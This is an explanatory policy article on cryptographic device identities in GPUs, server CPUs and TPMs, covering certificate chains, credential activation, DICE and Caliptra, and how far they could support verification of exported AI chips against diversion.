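# Chipmaker-signed device certificates in GPUs and server CPUs, and what they offer chip governance

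## What a signed device identity is

Many data-centre processors hold a secret number that nobody outside the chip should learn, and come with a certificate in which the chipmaker vouches for that number's public counterpart. A chip can use the two to prove over a network that it is a genuine product of its maker. Intel and AMD build this into server CPUs, and Nvidia builds it into data-centre GPUs, mostly for customers who want to run sensitive work on machines that somebody else operates.

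People who work on export controls and possible AI treaties have a different use in mind. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but once a chip has been exported, officials have trouble telling whether it stayed with the approved buyer or moved to a user or country they did not approve, which is known as diversion. A chip that can prove its identity looks like a good start on that problem, though how much it helps depends on exactly what the proof consists of.

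### Signatures, certificates and chains

The secret number is a *private key*. It is paired with a *public key*, which anyone may know. The holder of the private key can use it to compute a number called a *signature* from a message, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature fits that message. Nobody knows a practical way, with present computers, to compute the private key from a public key of realistic size. So a signature that passes the check must have come from something that holds the private key. A *device key* is a private key that one chip stores or derives from a secret fused into its silicon.

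RSA, a widely used signature scheme, works the same way with numbers small enough to do by hand. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. The signature *s* on a message *m*, a whole number from 0 to 32, is the remainder when *m*⁷ is divided by 33. The signature is valid if the remainder when *s*³ is divided by 33 equals *m*. A signature made with the private key always passes this test, because 33 = 3 × 11, and 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. This key protects nothing, because anybody can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the 7. Real RSA keys replace 33 with a number hundreds of digits long.

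A public key alone doesn't help the checker much, since anybody can generate a key pair and claim that it belongs to a chip. *RFC 5280* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes a *certificate* as a data structure that binds a public key to its owner, called the subject. A trusted authority signs the whole structure. Its fields include the names of the issuer and subject, the public key, the dates between which the certificate is valid, and a serial number, which identifies the certificate and need not match anything on the chip's label. In a *device certificate*, the signer vouches that the public key belongs to a genuine device.

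To test the signature on a certificate, the checker needs the signer's public key, and may need another certificate to verify that key. Certificates linked in this way form a *certificate chain*. Cooper and colleagues explain that chains are necessary because a checker starts with only a few public keys it can trust, and every other key has to be traced back to one of them. AMD's chain for server CPUs has three levels, according to a page on the IETF wiki: one root certificate, one certificate per product family, and one for the individual CPU at a given firmware level.

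The *vendor root* is at the top of a chipmaker's certificate chain. Its certificate is signed with its own key, so verifying that signature doesn't establish who made the certificate. The checker has to get the root key through a reliable channel beforehand and decide to trust it.

Certificates can also become unsafe to trust before they expire, for instance when somebody steals the private key. The issuer then revokes the certificate, and a careful checker does a *revocation check* to find out. One method uses a signed list of revoked serial numbers (a CRL), which the issuer publishes every hour, day or week, so a checker may keep accepting a stolen key until the next list appears. The other method, an online query (often through a protocol called OCSP), shortens the delay but requires the checker to trust the service that answers, whereas a signed list can safely pass through any server.

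### One check from start to finish

Suppose a chipmaker has sold an accelerator with the device key 7 and the public key (33, 3). An inspector who holds the chipmaker's root key wants to know whether that accelerator is at the other end of a network connection.

1. The inspector picks a *nonce*, a fresh random number, and sends it. Say it is 4.
2. The chip computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16 on division by 33. It sends back 16, along with its device certificate and the certificate for its product family.
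3. The inspector computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4. That is the nonce, so whatever answered holds the private key that belongs to (33, 3).
4. The inspector tests the signature on the device certificate with the family's public key, and the signature on the family certificate with the root key. Both pass, so the chipmaker did vouch for (33, 3).
5. The inspector looks for both certificates on the current revocation lists and finds neither.

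The nonce stops a recorded answer from being accepted. If someone stored the 16 and sent it again a week later, it would be wrong, because the inspector would have sent a different number, perhaps 5, for which the right answer is 14.

Real chips sign a report that contains both the nonce and *measurements*, which are cryptographic hashes of the device's firmware, software or configuration. The signed report is called an *attestation*. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the IETF's general architecture for remote attestation, points out that the nonce shows only that the device signed the report after the inspector chose the number. The measurements can be much older, because a device may take them at boot and store them until somebody asks.

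### Why a serial number is not enough

A serial number on a sticker reliably identifies a device only when nobody is trying to deceive the person checking it. In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced the indictment of three men over servers that allegedly went to China (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Prosecutors claim that the defendants stocked a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, and that cameras filmed one of them and a helper using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies (Fortune, 2026). The dummies then allegedly passed as real servers in a Commerce Department audit. The defendant allegedly filmed has since pleaded guilty to four counts (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). A second has pleaded not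 guilty, with a trial set for 2 November 2026, and the third is a fugitive (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*).

A serial number that software reads from the chip is harder to remove than a label but not much harder to fake, because the software runs on the owner's machine and the owner can make it return any number. A chip with a device key never has to disclose the key to identify itself. It uses the key to sign a nonce, a new number that the verifier sends for each check, so an old signature can't be reused.

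*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that inspectors use serial numbers as a first screen, then ask a powered-on chip for a cryptographic attestation as confirmation. The dummies in the warehouse did not work, so on their own they would have failed the attestation check immediately. An owner with a good network connection could still try forwarding the nonce to the real server in China and returning its answer, so the inspector would also have to confirm that the answer came from the box in the room.

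All of this assumes that the key stays inside the chip. According to Birkholz and colleagues, a common requirement is that even a device's owner must not be able to extract its key. The protections they list range from ordinary separation between programs to specialised hardware that resists attempts to open the chip package, disturb its power supply or clock, or pick up signals that leak from it during computation. If the manufacturer generates the key outside the chip and copies it in, a thief who gets the copy can impersonate the chip. If the chip generates its own key, the manufacturer has an easier job, but it must still make sure that the public key it certifies came from that chip.

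### Who does what

*RFC 9334* names the parties. The *attester* is the device that produces the evidence. The *endorser*, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device can produce trustworthy evidence, for example by signing a device certificate. The *verifier* appraises the evidence using the endorsement and a set of *reference values*, which are the measurements the manufacturer publishes as correct. The *relying party* acts on the verifier's result. It might be a hospital deciding whether to send patient records, or a regulator deciding whether to open an investigation.

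The inspector in the toy example was both verifier and relying party. A relying party that leaves the checking to a separate verifier needs to trust only that verifier's signature, which is convenient but exposes it to the verifier's mistakes and interests. One company can also fill several roles. Nvidia makes the GPUs, and its documentation lists three remote services of its own that verify the GPUs' attestations, supply reference values and answer revocation queries, respectively.

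### Three claims to keep apart

People often speak of a chip "attesting its identity" as if that were a single result. A successful check can support three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The chip is genuine. For this the chain has to lead back to the vendor root, and the device has to hold the matching private key.
- It is this particular chip. For this the key must belong to one chip only, and the checker must have a record that connects the key to the chip in question.
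- It runs this firmware. For this the signed measurements have to match the reference values.

A device can prove that it is genuine without revealing which device it is. Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes are designed for this purpose, and the checker learns only that the device belongs to a large set. But a company that wants only its own laptops on its network gets little from proof that a laptop is healthy and comes from the right manufacturer, since everyone else's laptops of that make would also pass. Birkholz and colleagues use this example to warn that a manufacturer's endorsement may not be enough to authorise a device. The company also needs something specific to each machine, such as a list of public keys.

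According to Nvidia's summary, GPU attestation proves that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. The summary doesn't mention telling one GPU from another. Most of Nvidia's customers probably don't need that, but it is an export regulator's main concern. Nvidia's attestation also carries no information about a chip's physical location, as *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips through mobile-phone networks, points out.

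### Why chipmakers built the chains

The main motive was *confidential computing*, in which hardware protects data in use from the machine's operator, and attestation proves to the user that the protection is on. A hospital that rents a GPU wants that proof before it uploads anything. Birkholz and colleagues list other uses, such as letting a network operator admit only machines in good condition, or helping a manufacturer hide the machine-learning model in its product from the customer. Data-centre operators also want to know that their installed hardware is authentic. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, describes verifiers that establish a device's authenticity before examining the rest of its report.

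In these cases the checker can usually withhold something the other side wants, such as data, a model or access to a network. Under *RFC 9334*, a relying party assumes that a device is not compliant until shown proof. The owner gets nothing if the device doesn't answer, and so has a strong reason to let it. A regulator is in a weaker position, because someone who holds a diverted GPU wants only to be left alone by the Commerce Department, and the GPU computes just as fast even if it never answers a nonce.

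### The argument for reusing them

Several proposals would use device keys for governance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends storing each chip's public key in a registry, so that a checker can compare an attestation with an ownership record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that tracks each advanced chip from fabrication to destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material, and rates such registries as feasible in the near term. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

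Avellar and Grunewald come closest to treating the existing hardware as ready. Their preferred location check would time a chip's replies to servers at known places, using attestation features that advanced AI chips already have. But their implementation steps include updating the firmware and giving each chip a unique secret key, which is slightly inconsistent with the idea that the keys are already there.

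The strong version of the claim is that the existing chains already suffice as the identity system for chip governance. It needs five premises.

1. The governed chips carry the chains. A chip without a certificate can't take part, and somebody has to track it by other means.

2. Each certificate names one physical chip, and goes on naming it. A registry entry from the day of export has to match the same chip years later. Some device keys depend partly on firmware or on the owner's settings, and when these change, the chip's key changes and the old certificate no longer fits. The Open Compute Project calls this deactivation and distinguishes it from revocation, because the certificate works again if the earlier firmware or setting returns.

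3. Only that chip can answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H100 has a private key but finds it unclear how well the chip protects it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access could potentially extract such keys. This failure is nastier than a missing certificate, which at least leaves a visible gap. A copied key produces a clean result for the wrong chip.

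4. The owner lets someone ask. A chip in a crate answers nobody, and neither does one on a network that the owner has cut off from outside. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that their location check gives little visibility during shipping and storage.

5. Someone whom both regulators and owners can rely on runs the root. Whoever controls the root key can certify a chip that does not exist. The Open Compute Project draft would let a data-centre operator issue certificates for its devices under a root of its own, partly as insurance against a break-in at the chipmaker. That makes sense for the operator, but a regulator who relied on such a root would be trusting the signature of the party under inspection.

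## TPM endorsement certificates, the first mass-deployed device identities

Ordinary PCs had device certificates long before GPUs did. The certificates are in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that stores keys and records what a computer loads at start-up. A TPM can be *discrete*, meaning a separate chip on the motherboard from a supplier such as Infineon, or *firmware*, meaning a program in a protected part of the PC's processor or chipset. Intel calls its firmware TPM PTT, and AMD calls its version fTPM. Most processors and motherboards of the past decade include a firmware TPM, according to the *Windows Security Requirements FAQ* that the competitive gaming platform FACEIT wrote for its players.

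### The endorsement key

The TPM's device key is its *endorsement key*. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind the TPM standard, sets out the rules for this key in the *TCG EK Credential Profile* (2024), a public-review draft. Each TPM holds a large random number, the seed, which nobody can read out. The TPM computes the endorsement key from the seed and a template, which specifies the type of key and its permitted uses. The same seed and template always give the same key, so the TPM can delete the key and recompute it later. Either the TPM generates the seed or the manufacturer injects it at the factory, and software can read from the TPM which happened.

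The TPM maker, or sometimes the PC maker, then signs an *endorsement certificate* for the public half of the key. A PC's certificate typically lasts 5 to 10 years. For servers and network equipment, the group recommends an expiry date at the end of the year 9999.

The key may not last that long, because a command can replace the seed it is generated from. After that, nobody can recreate the old key, and its certificate is useless. The group expects some companies to do this when they refurbish PCs, but requires servers to keep their seed permanently.

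### Credential activation

In the earlier toy example, the accelerator signed the inspector's nonce with its device key. A PC's endorsement key normally can't sign anything, because the template allows it only to decrypt. *Endorsement Keys are (Generally) Decrypt-Only*, part of a tutorial on TPM attestation, explains that the checker instead encrypts a secret with the public key and sees whether the TPM can recover it.

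The toy key also works for encryption. To encrypt the secret 5 with the public key (33, 3), the checker computes 5³ = 125, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 26. Decrypting it requires the private key, 7. The TPM computes 26⁷ = 8,031,810,176 and divides by 33, and the remainder is the secret, 5.

This proves that a genuine TPM is present, but nobody has signed a report yet. For that the TPM creates a separate *attestation key*. Before a certificate authority vouches for the attestation key, it has to make sure that the key is in the same TPM as the endorsement key. The procedure is *credential activation*:

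1. The TPM creates an attestation key with restrictions that stop the PC's software from using it to sign a forged report.
2. The PC sends the authority its endorsement certificate, along with the public part of the attestation key, which lists those restrictions.
3. The authority follows the certificate chain to the TPM maker's root. It checks the restrictions and hashes the public part of the attestation key to get the key's *name*.
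4. The authority picks a random secret and encrypts it with the public endorsement key, in such a way that decryption also depends on the name.
5. The TPM decrypts the message, and releases the secret only if it holds a key with exactly that name.
6. The PC sends the secret back, and the authority signs a certificate for the attestation key.

The name stops a PC's owner who has a real TPM from passing off an attestation key generated in ordinary software, where it can sign anything. If the owner claims that the key has the right restrictions, the authority computes a name that matches no key in the TPM, so the TPM doesn't release the secret. If the owner admits that the key lacks those restrictions, the authority rejects it in step 3.

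After activation, the attestation key signs the TPM's attestations, called *quotes*, which anyone who trusts the authority can check. The decrypted secret is proof only to the authority, which already knew the secret and so can't use the TPM's answer to prove anything to a third party.

### Privacy CAs and anonymous attestation

TPMs have separate endorsement and attestation keys to protect privacy. An endorsement key is unique to its TPM and lasts for years, so if it were used for signing, two websites could compare signatures and find out that the same PC had visited both. The Trusted Computing Group therefore advises against signing with it on devices that belong to a person. The owner can instead use a different attestation key for each website, and only the authority that certified those keys, called a *privacy CA*, knows that they belong to the same TPM.

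A privacy CA has to be online whenever somebody needs a new key, yet it must protect its signing key as securely as an authority that normally works offline. It can also let websites identify a TPM by sharing its records with them. Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, proposed a scheme without this weakness, which the Trusted Computing Group adopted. The TPM holds a secret number *f*, which an issuer signs without learning it. The TPM can then prove to anyone that it holds a signed secret without revealing the secret or the signature, so even the issuer can't tell which TPM produced the proof.

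Along with the proof, the TPM sends the remainder when *ζᶠ* is divided by a large prime, where *ζ* is a number both sides agree on. If *ζ* is new and random each time, nobody can link two visits. If a website always uses the same *ζ*, the TPM always sends the same value, which serves as a pseudonym for that machine. If somebody extracts the secret *f* and publishes it, checkers can compute the value themselves and reject anyone who sends it. However, Camenisch, Chen and colleagues found in *One TPM to Bind Them All* that the TPM 2.0 commands for anonymous attestation had severe shortcomings and that the published security proofs were wrong.

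An export regulator wants to identify individual devices. The Trusted Computing Group's profile treats unique identification as critical for servers and lets their endorsement keys sign. Google's cloud gives its virtual TPMs a signing endorsement key as well as a decrypting one. But the PC design, in which the endorsement key can only decrypt, has also spread into data centres. The switch trays covered by NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) use it, and a separate key with an Nvidia certificate signs their quotes. A regulator who receives such a quote can identify the TPM only if somebody kept a record of which signing key belongs to which endorsement key.

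Pseudonyms might still be useful for a treaty, because an inspector could in principle fix *ζ* and count the distinct chips in a building without learning which chips they were. A registry that matches each chip to an owner would need the ordinary certificate.

### Platform certificates

An endorsement certificate identifies a TPM, but someone with a soldering iron can move a discrete TPM to another motherboard. To address this, the PC maker signs a *platform certificate* that links a particular endorsement certificate to a particular machine. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) recommends platform certificates to anyone who needs to know that the expected TPM is in the expected device.

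Not every machine has an endorsement certificate. The Trusted Computing Group's *Infrastructure CMC Profile for EK/Platform Certificate Enrollment for TPMv1.2 Specification*, guidance for the older TPM 1.2, warns that people often assume the TPM and PC makers issue both endorsement and platform certificates during manufacture, but that this often doesn't happen.

The problem is milder for an accelerator that keeps its key on the same piece of silicon as its processing units, because the regulator mostly cares about the chip, not the server around it. But if the key is in a separate component on the board, a smuggler could move that component to a dummy board and use it to fake the presence of a GPU that is somewhere else.

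### The effect of Windows 11

TPMs mostly interested corporate IT departments until Microsoft required TPM 2.0 for Windows 11, which made them standard equipment. Epic Games estimates that about 95% of Fortnite's PC players have machines compatible with Windows 11. When FACEIT announced that it would require TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot (which blocks unsigned software at start-up) from November 2025, 95% of its players already used both, according to Dust2.us' *FACEIT announces major anti-cheat update* (2025). The share among all PCs is likely lower, because gamers probably own newer PCs than most people. Even a working TPM may lack an endorsement certificate, because some leave the factory without one.

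Riot Games developer mirageofpenguins, in *dev vanguard x lol*, called Microsoft's enforcement of Windows 11's TPM requirement "relatively weak and easily bypassable", and Riot runs its own check for a TPM. Still, under 1% of League of Legends players on Windows 11 had bypassed the requirement, according to Riot's count in TechSpot's *League of Legends receives controversial Vanguard anti-cheat*.

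One company's requirement put device identities into a very large number of machines, with little effort from their owners. Governments could do the same for accelerators by making device identities a condition of export, and there are far fewer chipmakers to persuade than there were PC makers. This would not affect accelerators that have already shipped.

### Many roots, no central list

Each TPM maker runs its own root, so a checker who wants to accept any PC has to collect all the roots. The Trusted Computing Group also leaves revocation to the makers and prescribes no procedure for recovering from the theft of a maker's signing key. The system has worked for years without a central list of TPMs. The closest thing in the profile is a private list that a device manufacturer can keep of the endorsement certificates of every TPM it has bought. Whoever issues further identities for the manufacturer's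 products can then check requests against that list.

Collecting the root certificates should be easier for accelerators, since only a handful of companies design the advanced ones. The lack of a list of chips would be a more serious problem, because without a record that a chip exists, a regulator can't notice when it fails to report. Accelerator makers could realistically compile such a record, because they sell fewer and more expensive units, many of them in bulk to large buyers.

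### Bans in online games

Online games look like a precedent for action against individual devices. Riot's League of Legends is free, and a replacement account cost about $1.99 in 2024, so banning accounts did little to deter cheats. mirageofpenguins described the TPM as an "extremely non-fungible form of hardware ID" and wrote that Riot could easily "banish the chip from this realm forever". The statement is clearly about singling out one chip, though it describes what Riot can do and doesn't document any bans.

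Other publishers describe different uses of the TPM. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) explains how the TPM's start-up records show whether a Call of Duty player's PC loaded only trusted software. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) announces that players whose PCs fail this check will be matched separately and have fewer game modes. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) for the test version of Black Ops 7 describes permanent bans as bans on accounts. FACEIT verifies the TPM's signature on the start-up measurements. It can also review a hardware ID for each player, according to FACEIT's *CS2 Anti-Cheat Measures*, but a hardware ID can come from other parts of a PC, such as its disk. EA's *Secure Boot Information* (2025) is closer to Riot's approach. It lists hardware-ID spoofing among the kinds of cheating that features such as the TPM help EA combat,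 but doesn't explain how.

This is mostly evidence about what a PC loaded, not which PC it was. Games show that attestation can work as an entry check for a huge number of machines, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can maintain a blacklist of individual chips.

The entry checks also produce false alarms. Activision acknowledges that some PCs fail because of faulty hardware or firmware, and that certain versions of AMD's firmware TPM return an error until the owner updates the machine. A regulator who treated every failed check as a sign of diversion would accuse honest data centres.

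Banning an accelerator would hurt its owner much more than banning a PC hurts a cheater, who can buy another motherboard or processor. But Riot can enforce a ban because players need its servers, while an accelerator in a private cluster can run without anything from the regulator.

### The Infineon flaw

In October 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, disclosed a flaw in the software library that Infineon's security chips used to generate RSA keys. An RSA key starts from two secret primes, which in the toy key are 3 and 11. To find primes quickly, Infineon's code considered only numbers of the form

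*p* = *k* · *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of many small primes, *k* and *a* are random, and "mod *M*" means the remainder on division by *M*. Take *M* = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. A large prime can leave any of 48 remainders on division by 210, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12. For the much larger *M* in real keys, the loss is so severe that an attacker can guess enough about the remainder, and a method invented by Don Coppersmith then finds the rest of the prime. The attacker needs only the public key and never has to touch the device.

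Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* gives the researchers' estimates of the computing time needed to break a key. A 1024-bit key would take less than 45 days on one processor on average. A 2048-bit key would take about 50 processor-years, or a month on 600 processors.

The repair took months. Microsoft's *Vulnerability in TPM could allow Security Feature Bypass* (2017) told customers to install the updates and then re-enrol in the security services they used. Fujitsu's *Infineon TPM Vulnerability* lists firmware fixes by laptop model, with release dates as late as February 2018. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), Estonia, whose national identity cards used Infineon chips, blocked the vulnerable cards on 3 November 2017 and replaced their certificates nationwide.

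A similar repair would in some ways be easier for accelerators, because a few large operators with professional staff run many of them. But someone holding a diverted chip has no reason to enrol it again, whereas Estonians needed their cards to work. Infineon was one of several TPM suppliers, as Samuels (2017) pointed out, so many PCs were unaffected, but a flaw in Nvidia's keys could affect a large share of the chips that export controls cover.

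At an assumed five cents per processor-hour, 50 processor-years cost about $22,000. Hardly anyone would spend that to impersonate a gaming PC, but a smuggler might well pay it to give a clean identity to a server worth several hundred thousand dollars.

A weak endorsement key would be harder to replace than a key the TPM generated for its user. Somebody would have to sign a new certificate after the TPM had left the factory, and the Trusted Computing Group makes support for that optional. Its 2024 draft adds another remedy, the *firmware-limited* endorsement key, which depends on both a secret and a hash of the TPM's firmware. Once the owner installs a fix, the TPM has a new key that the faulty firmware can't access. But somebody would have to connect the new key to the old registry entry after every firmware change, even a harmless one.

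## How DICE and Caliptra derive an identity at boot

A firmware-limited endorsement key changes whenever the TPM's firmware does. Many chips without a TPM tie their keys to their firmware in a similar way, using a scheme called the *Device Identifier Composition Engine* (DICE). The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) requires such a chip to have a secret, a one-way function, and a way to lock the secret once the chip has used it.

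### The derivation

The secret is a random number called the *unique device secret* (UDS), different in every device. After each reset, a small engine runs before any other code that could reach the secret:

1. It hashes the first layer of firmware.
2. It combines this hash with the UDS to get a second secret, the *compound device identifier* (CDI).
3. It blocks access to the UDS and erases any leftover copies from memory.
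4. It starts the first layer and hands over the CDI.

The usual formula is

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(firmware))

where H is a hash function and HMAC is a standard method of hashing a message together with a secret key. The Trusted Computing Group also allows a plain hash of the two values joined end to end, but notes that HMAC protects the UDS better. With either method, somebody who knows the CDI and the firmware can't work out the UDS.

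Despite its name, the CDI is a secret that the device doesn't show to a checker. Like the seed in a TPM, it always gives the same key pair. The first layer then hashes the second layer of firmware and mixes the hash with the CDI to get a new secret, from which it derives the second layer's key pair. It signs a certificate containing the new public key and the hash, then passes the new secret, but not the CDI, to the second layer. Later layers can do the same, which produces a certificate chain inside the chip.

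### One changed byte

An example with small numbers shows which keys a firmware update affects. Suppose the UDS is 5 and the first layer consists of the bytes 3, 1 and 4. Our toy hash is the sum of the bytes, which is 8. To combine a secret with a hash, we add them, raise 2 to the power of the sum, and take the remainder after dividing by 19. The secret and hash add up to 5 + 8 = 13, and 2¹³ = 8,192 leaves a remainder of 3, which is the CDI. If the second layer's toy hash is 6, the next sum is 3 + 6 = 9, and 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 18, which is the second layer's secret.

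If the last byte of the first layer changes from 4 to 5, the hash becomes 9, and the CDI comes from 2¹⁴ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 6 instead of 3. The second layer is unchanged, but its secret now comes from 2¹² = 4,096, which leaves 11 instead of 18. Both layers therefore have new keys, and the old certificates no longer match them. The UDS is still 5, so a key derived from the UDS alone would stay the same.

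If the changed byte is in the second layer instead, that layer's hash goes from 6 to 7, the CDI stays at 3, and the second secret changes to 17. Updating a layer replaces the keys of that layer and all later layers, but not those of earlier layers.

This helps against malware, because a malicious first layer receives the 6 and can't compute the 3, so it can't sign with the genuine firmware's key. If a bug exposes a layer's secret, patching that layer automatically gives the device new keys, as Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification* points out. No patch helps if the UDS itself leaks, because the thief can recompute every key derived from it. Someone else may also know the UDS from the start, since the Trusted Computing Group allows provisioning methods in which the manufacturer or owner knows it.

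The manufacturer decides how often the identity changes. If the first layer is in read-only memory (ROM), which the manufacturer fixes when it makes the chip, the CDI lasts as long as the chip. If the first layer is ordinary firmware, every update to it produces a new CDI, and the standard leaves the manufacturer to connect the new identity to the old one. A regulator would therefore need to know what the first layer is before relying on a DICE identity.

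The measurement doesn't include the engine itself. Some manufacturers can update the engine through a process they control, and the Trusted Computing Group recommends that these updates leave the CDI unchanged. This is convenient, but a checker then can't tell from the keys whether the manufacturer has replaced the engine.

### Caliptra's four identities

*Caliptra* is an open-source hardware block that implements DICE. Chip designers can build it into a CPU, GPU, network adapter or storage controller instead of designing their own. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia established it in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, by Microsoft's Bryankel (2025). CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-hardware group under the Linux Foundation, hosts the version 2.0 specification, which lists the block's size as about a quarter of a square millimetre. Caliptra generates its certificate chain in under 200 milliseconds.

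The chain starts with a long-lasting *initial device identity* (IDevID), followed by a *local device identity* (LDevID), which the owner can change, and two *alias identities*, which depend on the firmware.

| Identity | What its key depends on | Who signs its certificate | When the key changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | The UDS | The chipmaker | Never |
| Local | The UDS and random bits that the owner can burn into fuses | The initial identity | When the owner burns new bits |
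| First-firmware alias | All of the above, the first updatable firmware and the security settings, such as debug mode | The local identity | When any of these change |
| Runtime alias | All of the above and the main firmware | The first-firmware alias | When any of these change |

The Open Compute Project explains that Caliptra's first measured layer is its ROM, which holds the initial key. A firmware update therefore can't change the initial identity.

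A registry could index chips by their initial identity, because its certificate is unique to the device and valid until the end of the year 9999. Caliptra also has fuses for a 128-bit manufacturer serial number, which appears in every certificate that the chip generates. The registry would still need the public key to check the chip's responses, but the serial number could link that key to sales records if the chipmaker uses the same number in them. Version 2.0 supports both a conventional and a quantum-resistant initial key, and a registry would ideally store both.

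A short-lived key below the runtime alias, rather than the initial key, signs the inspector's nonce. This short-lived key depends on the order in which firmware ran. In an example from CHIPS Alliance, a processor updates from microcode A to B to C without restarting. When it next restarts, it boots directly into C and has a different signing key, even though it runs the same code. The checker follows the certificates up to the initial identity and looks up that identity in the registry, so the registry entry stays valid after updates and restarts.

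Caliptra's designers want owners to rely on the initial identity as little as possible. Nobody can renew it, so a thief who reads the UDS before delivery can impersonate the chip for the rest of its life. To prevent this, a new owner burns random bits into the fuses and records the resulting local identity. The owner then refuses any other local identity for that chip, even one with a valid signature from the initial key. The thief can't compute the new key without the new bits.

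This protects an honest owner from a dishonest supplier, but an export regulator is worried about a dishonest owner. The owner chooses the bits and can change the local identity as long as some fuses remain unused. An inspector could watch the owner fill all 32 bytes of these fuses before export, then record both identities. The owner should then have nothing left to change, and a UDS stolen earlier would be useless against a checker who insists on the recorded local identity. CHIPS Alliance confirms that Caliptra's identities still work once the fuses are full, but the owner would lose a security feature it might have wanted.

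### From power-on to a signed report

The fuses hold the UDS in encrypted form, and Caliptra's hardware contains the decryption key, which is the same for a whole class of chips. CHIPS Alliance expects that an attacker could extract this key by taking one chip apart, and advises designers to assume it provides no protection after a number of quarters. Lasting protection has to come from the fuses, which should be so hard to read that an attacker's attempt to read them destroys the chip.

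On a cold start, boot proceeds as follows:

1. Caliptra's hardware decrypts the UDS, uses it to derive the initial identity, and erases it. The ROM can use the resulting key but never sees the UDS.
2. The ROM derives the local identity and signs its certificate with the initial key.
3. The ROM checks the chipmaker's and the owner's signatures on Caliptra's firmware. It then hashes the first part, derives the first-firmware alias and signs its certificate with the local key.
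4. The first firmware hashes the main firmware, derives the runtime alias, signs its certificate and hands over control.
5. The main firmware collects measurements from the rest of the chip and signs attestations on request.

Caliptra has two modes, which differ in how much of the larger chip it controls. In *passive mode*, the larger chip loads its own firmware and reports the measurements to Caliptra. In *subsystem mode*, new in version 2.0, Caliptra also authorises the rest of the chip's firmware before it runs.

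In passive mode, Caliptra can sign a valid attestation that contains a false firmware measurement if the larger chip's own start-up code supplies one. The attestation would still identify the chip correctly.

### The signing request at the factory

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* lists two things that a chip needs before it is fully operational: the contents of its fuses and a certificate for its initial identity. The chipmaker signs that certificate during production:

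1. The factory burns a 512-bit seed for the UDS into the fuses. In subsystem mode the chip's own random-number generator can supply it. Otherwise it comes from equipment outside Caliptra.
2. The factory starts the chip in a manufacturing state and sets a bit that asks for a *certificate signing request*.
3. Caliptra's ROM derives the initial key pair and writes the request, which contains the public key and a signature made with the private key.
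4. Factory equipment reads the request and passes it to the chipmaker's provisioning authority. The authority keeps its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without releasing the key.
5. The authority signs the certificate. CHIPS Alliance recommends storing the signature in the chip's fuses and a template in its firmware, from which the chip can rebuild the whole certificate.

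The owner can later add certificates under a root of its own, but the first signature is the chipmaker's.

The signature on a certificate request doesn't prove that the request came from a chip. CHIPS Alliance warns that somebody on the production line could replace a chip's request with their own, and the certificate authority would then certify a key that exists only in the attacker's software. Caliptra 1.0 doesn't fully prevent this substitution. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of requests so that the factory can detect a substitute.

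Compromised equipment could also inject the same seed into several chips. Chips of the same class that shared a seed would also have the same initial key, so a registry would record them as one chip. If one were in an approved data centre and another had been smuggled abroad, the first could pass every check for both. Letting each chip generate its own seed reduces this risk, because no outside machine has to supply it.

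CHIPS Alliance argues that chipmakers have good reasons to guard against such attacks, since they use the same certificates to handle returned chips and for confidential computing. This is plausible for attacks that hurt customers, but less reassuring if the chipmaker's own staff are helping a customer deceive a regulator.

### Which chips contain it

Announced plans for Caliptra well outnumber the products confirmed to include it. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* forecast early on that it would go into every data-centre chip from Microsoft, Google, AMD and Nvidia. When the partners finalised version 1.0 in 2024, Google said it was integrating Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers to include it in CPUs, GPUs and other components, according to Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon*. CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra as a "committed intercept" for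 Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products, a chip-industry term for a firm plan to include it in a future generation. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" but doesn't name any chips.

AMD's sixth-generation EPYC, codenamed Venice, probably contains Caliptra and is the best case among shipping CPUs, though this is an inference from two feature lists. AMD lists "Integrated Caliptra" among its security features, along with protection against physical and side-channel attacks and limited support for quantum-resistant cryptography. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* gives a very similar set of features as new in Venice.

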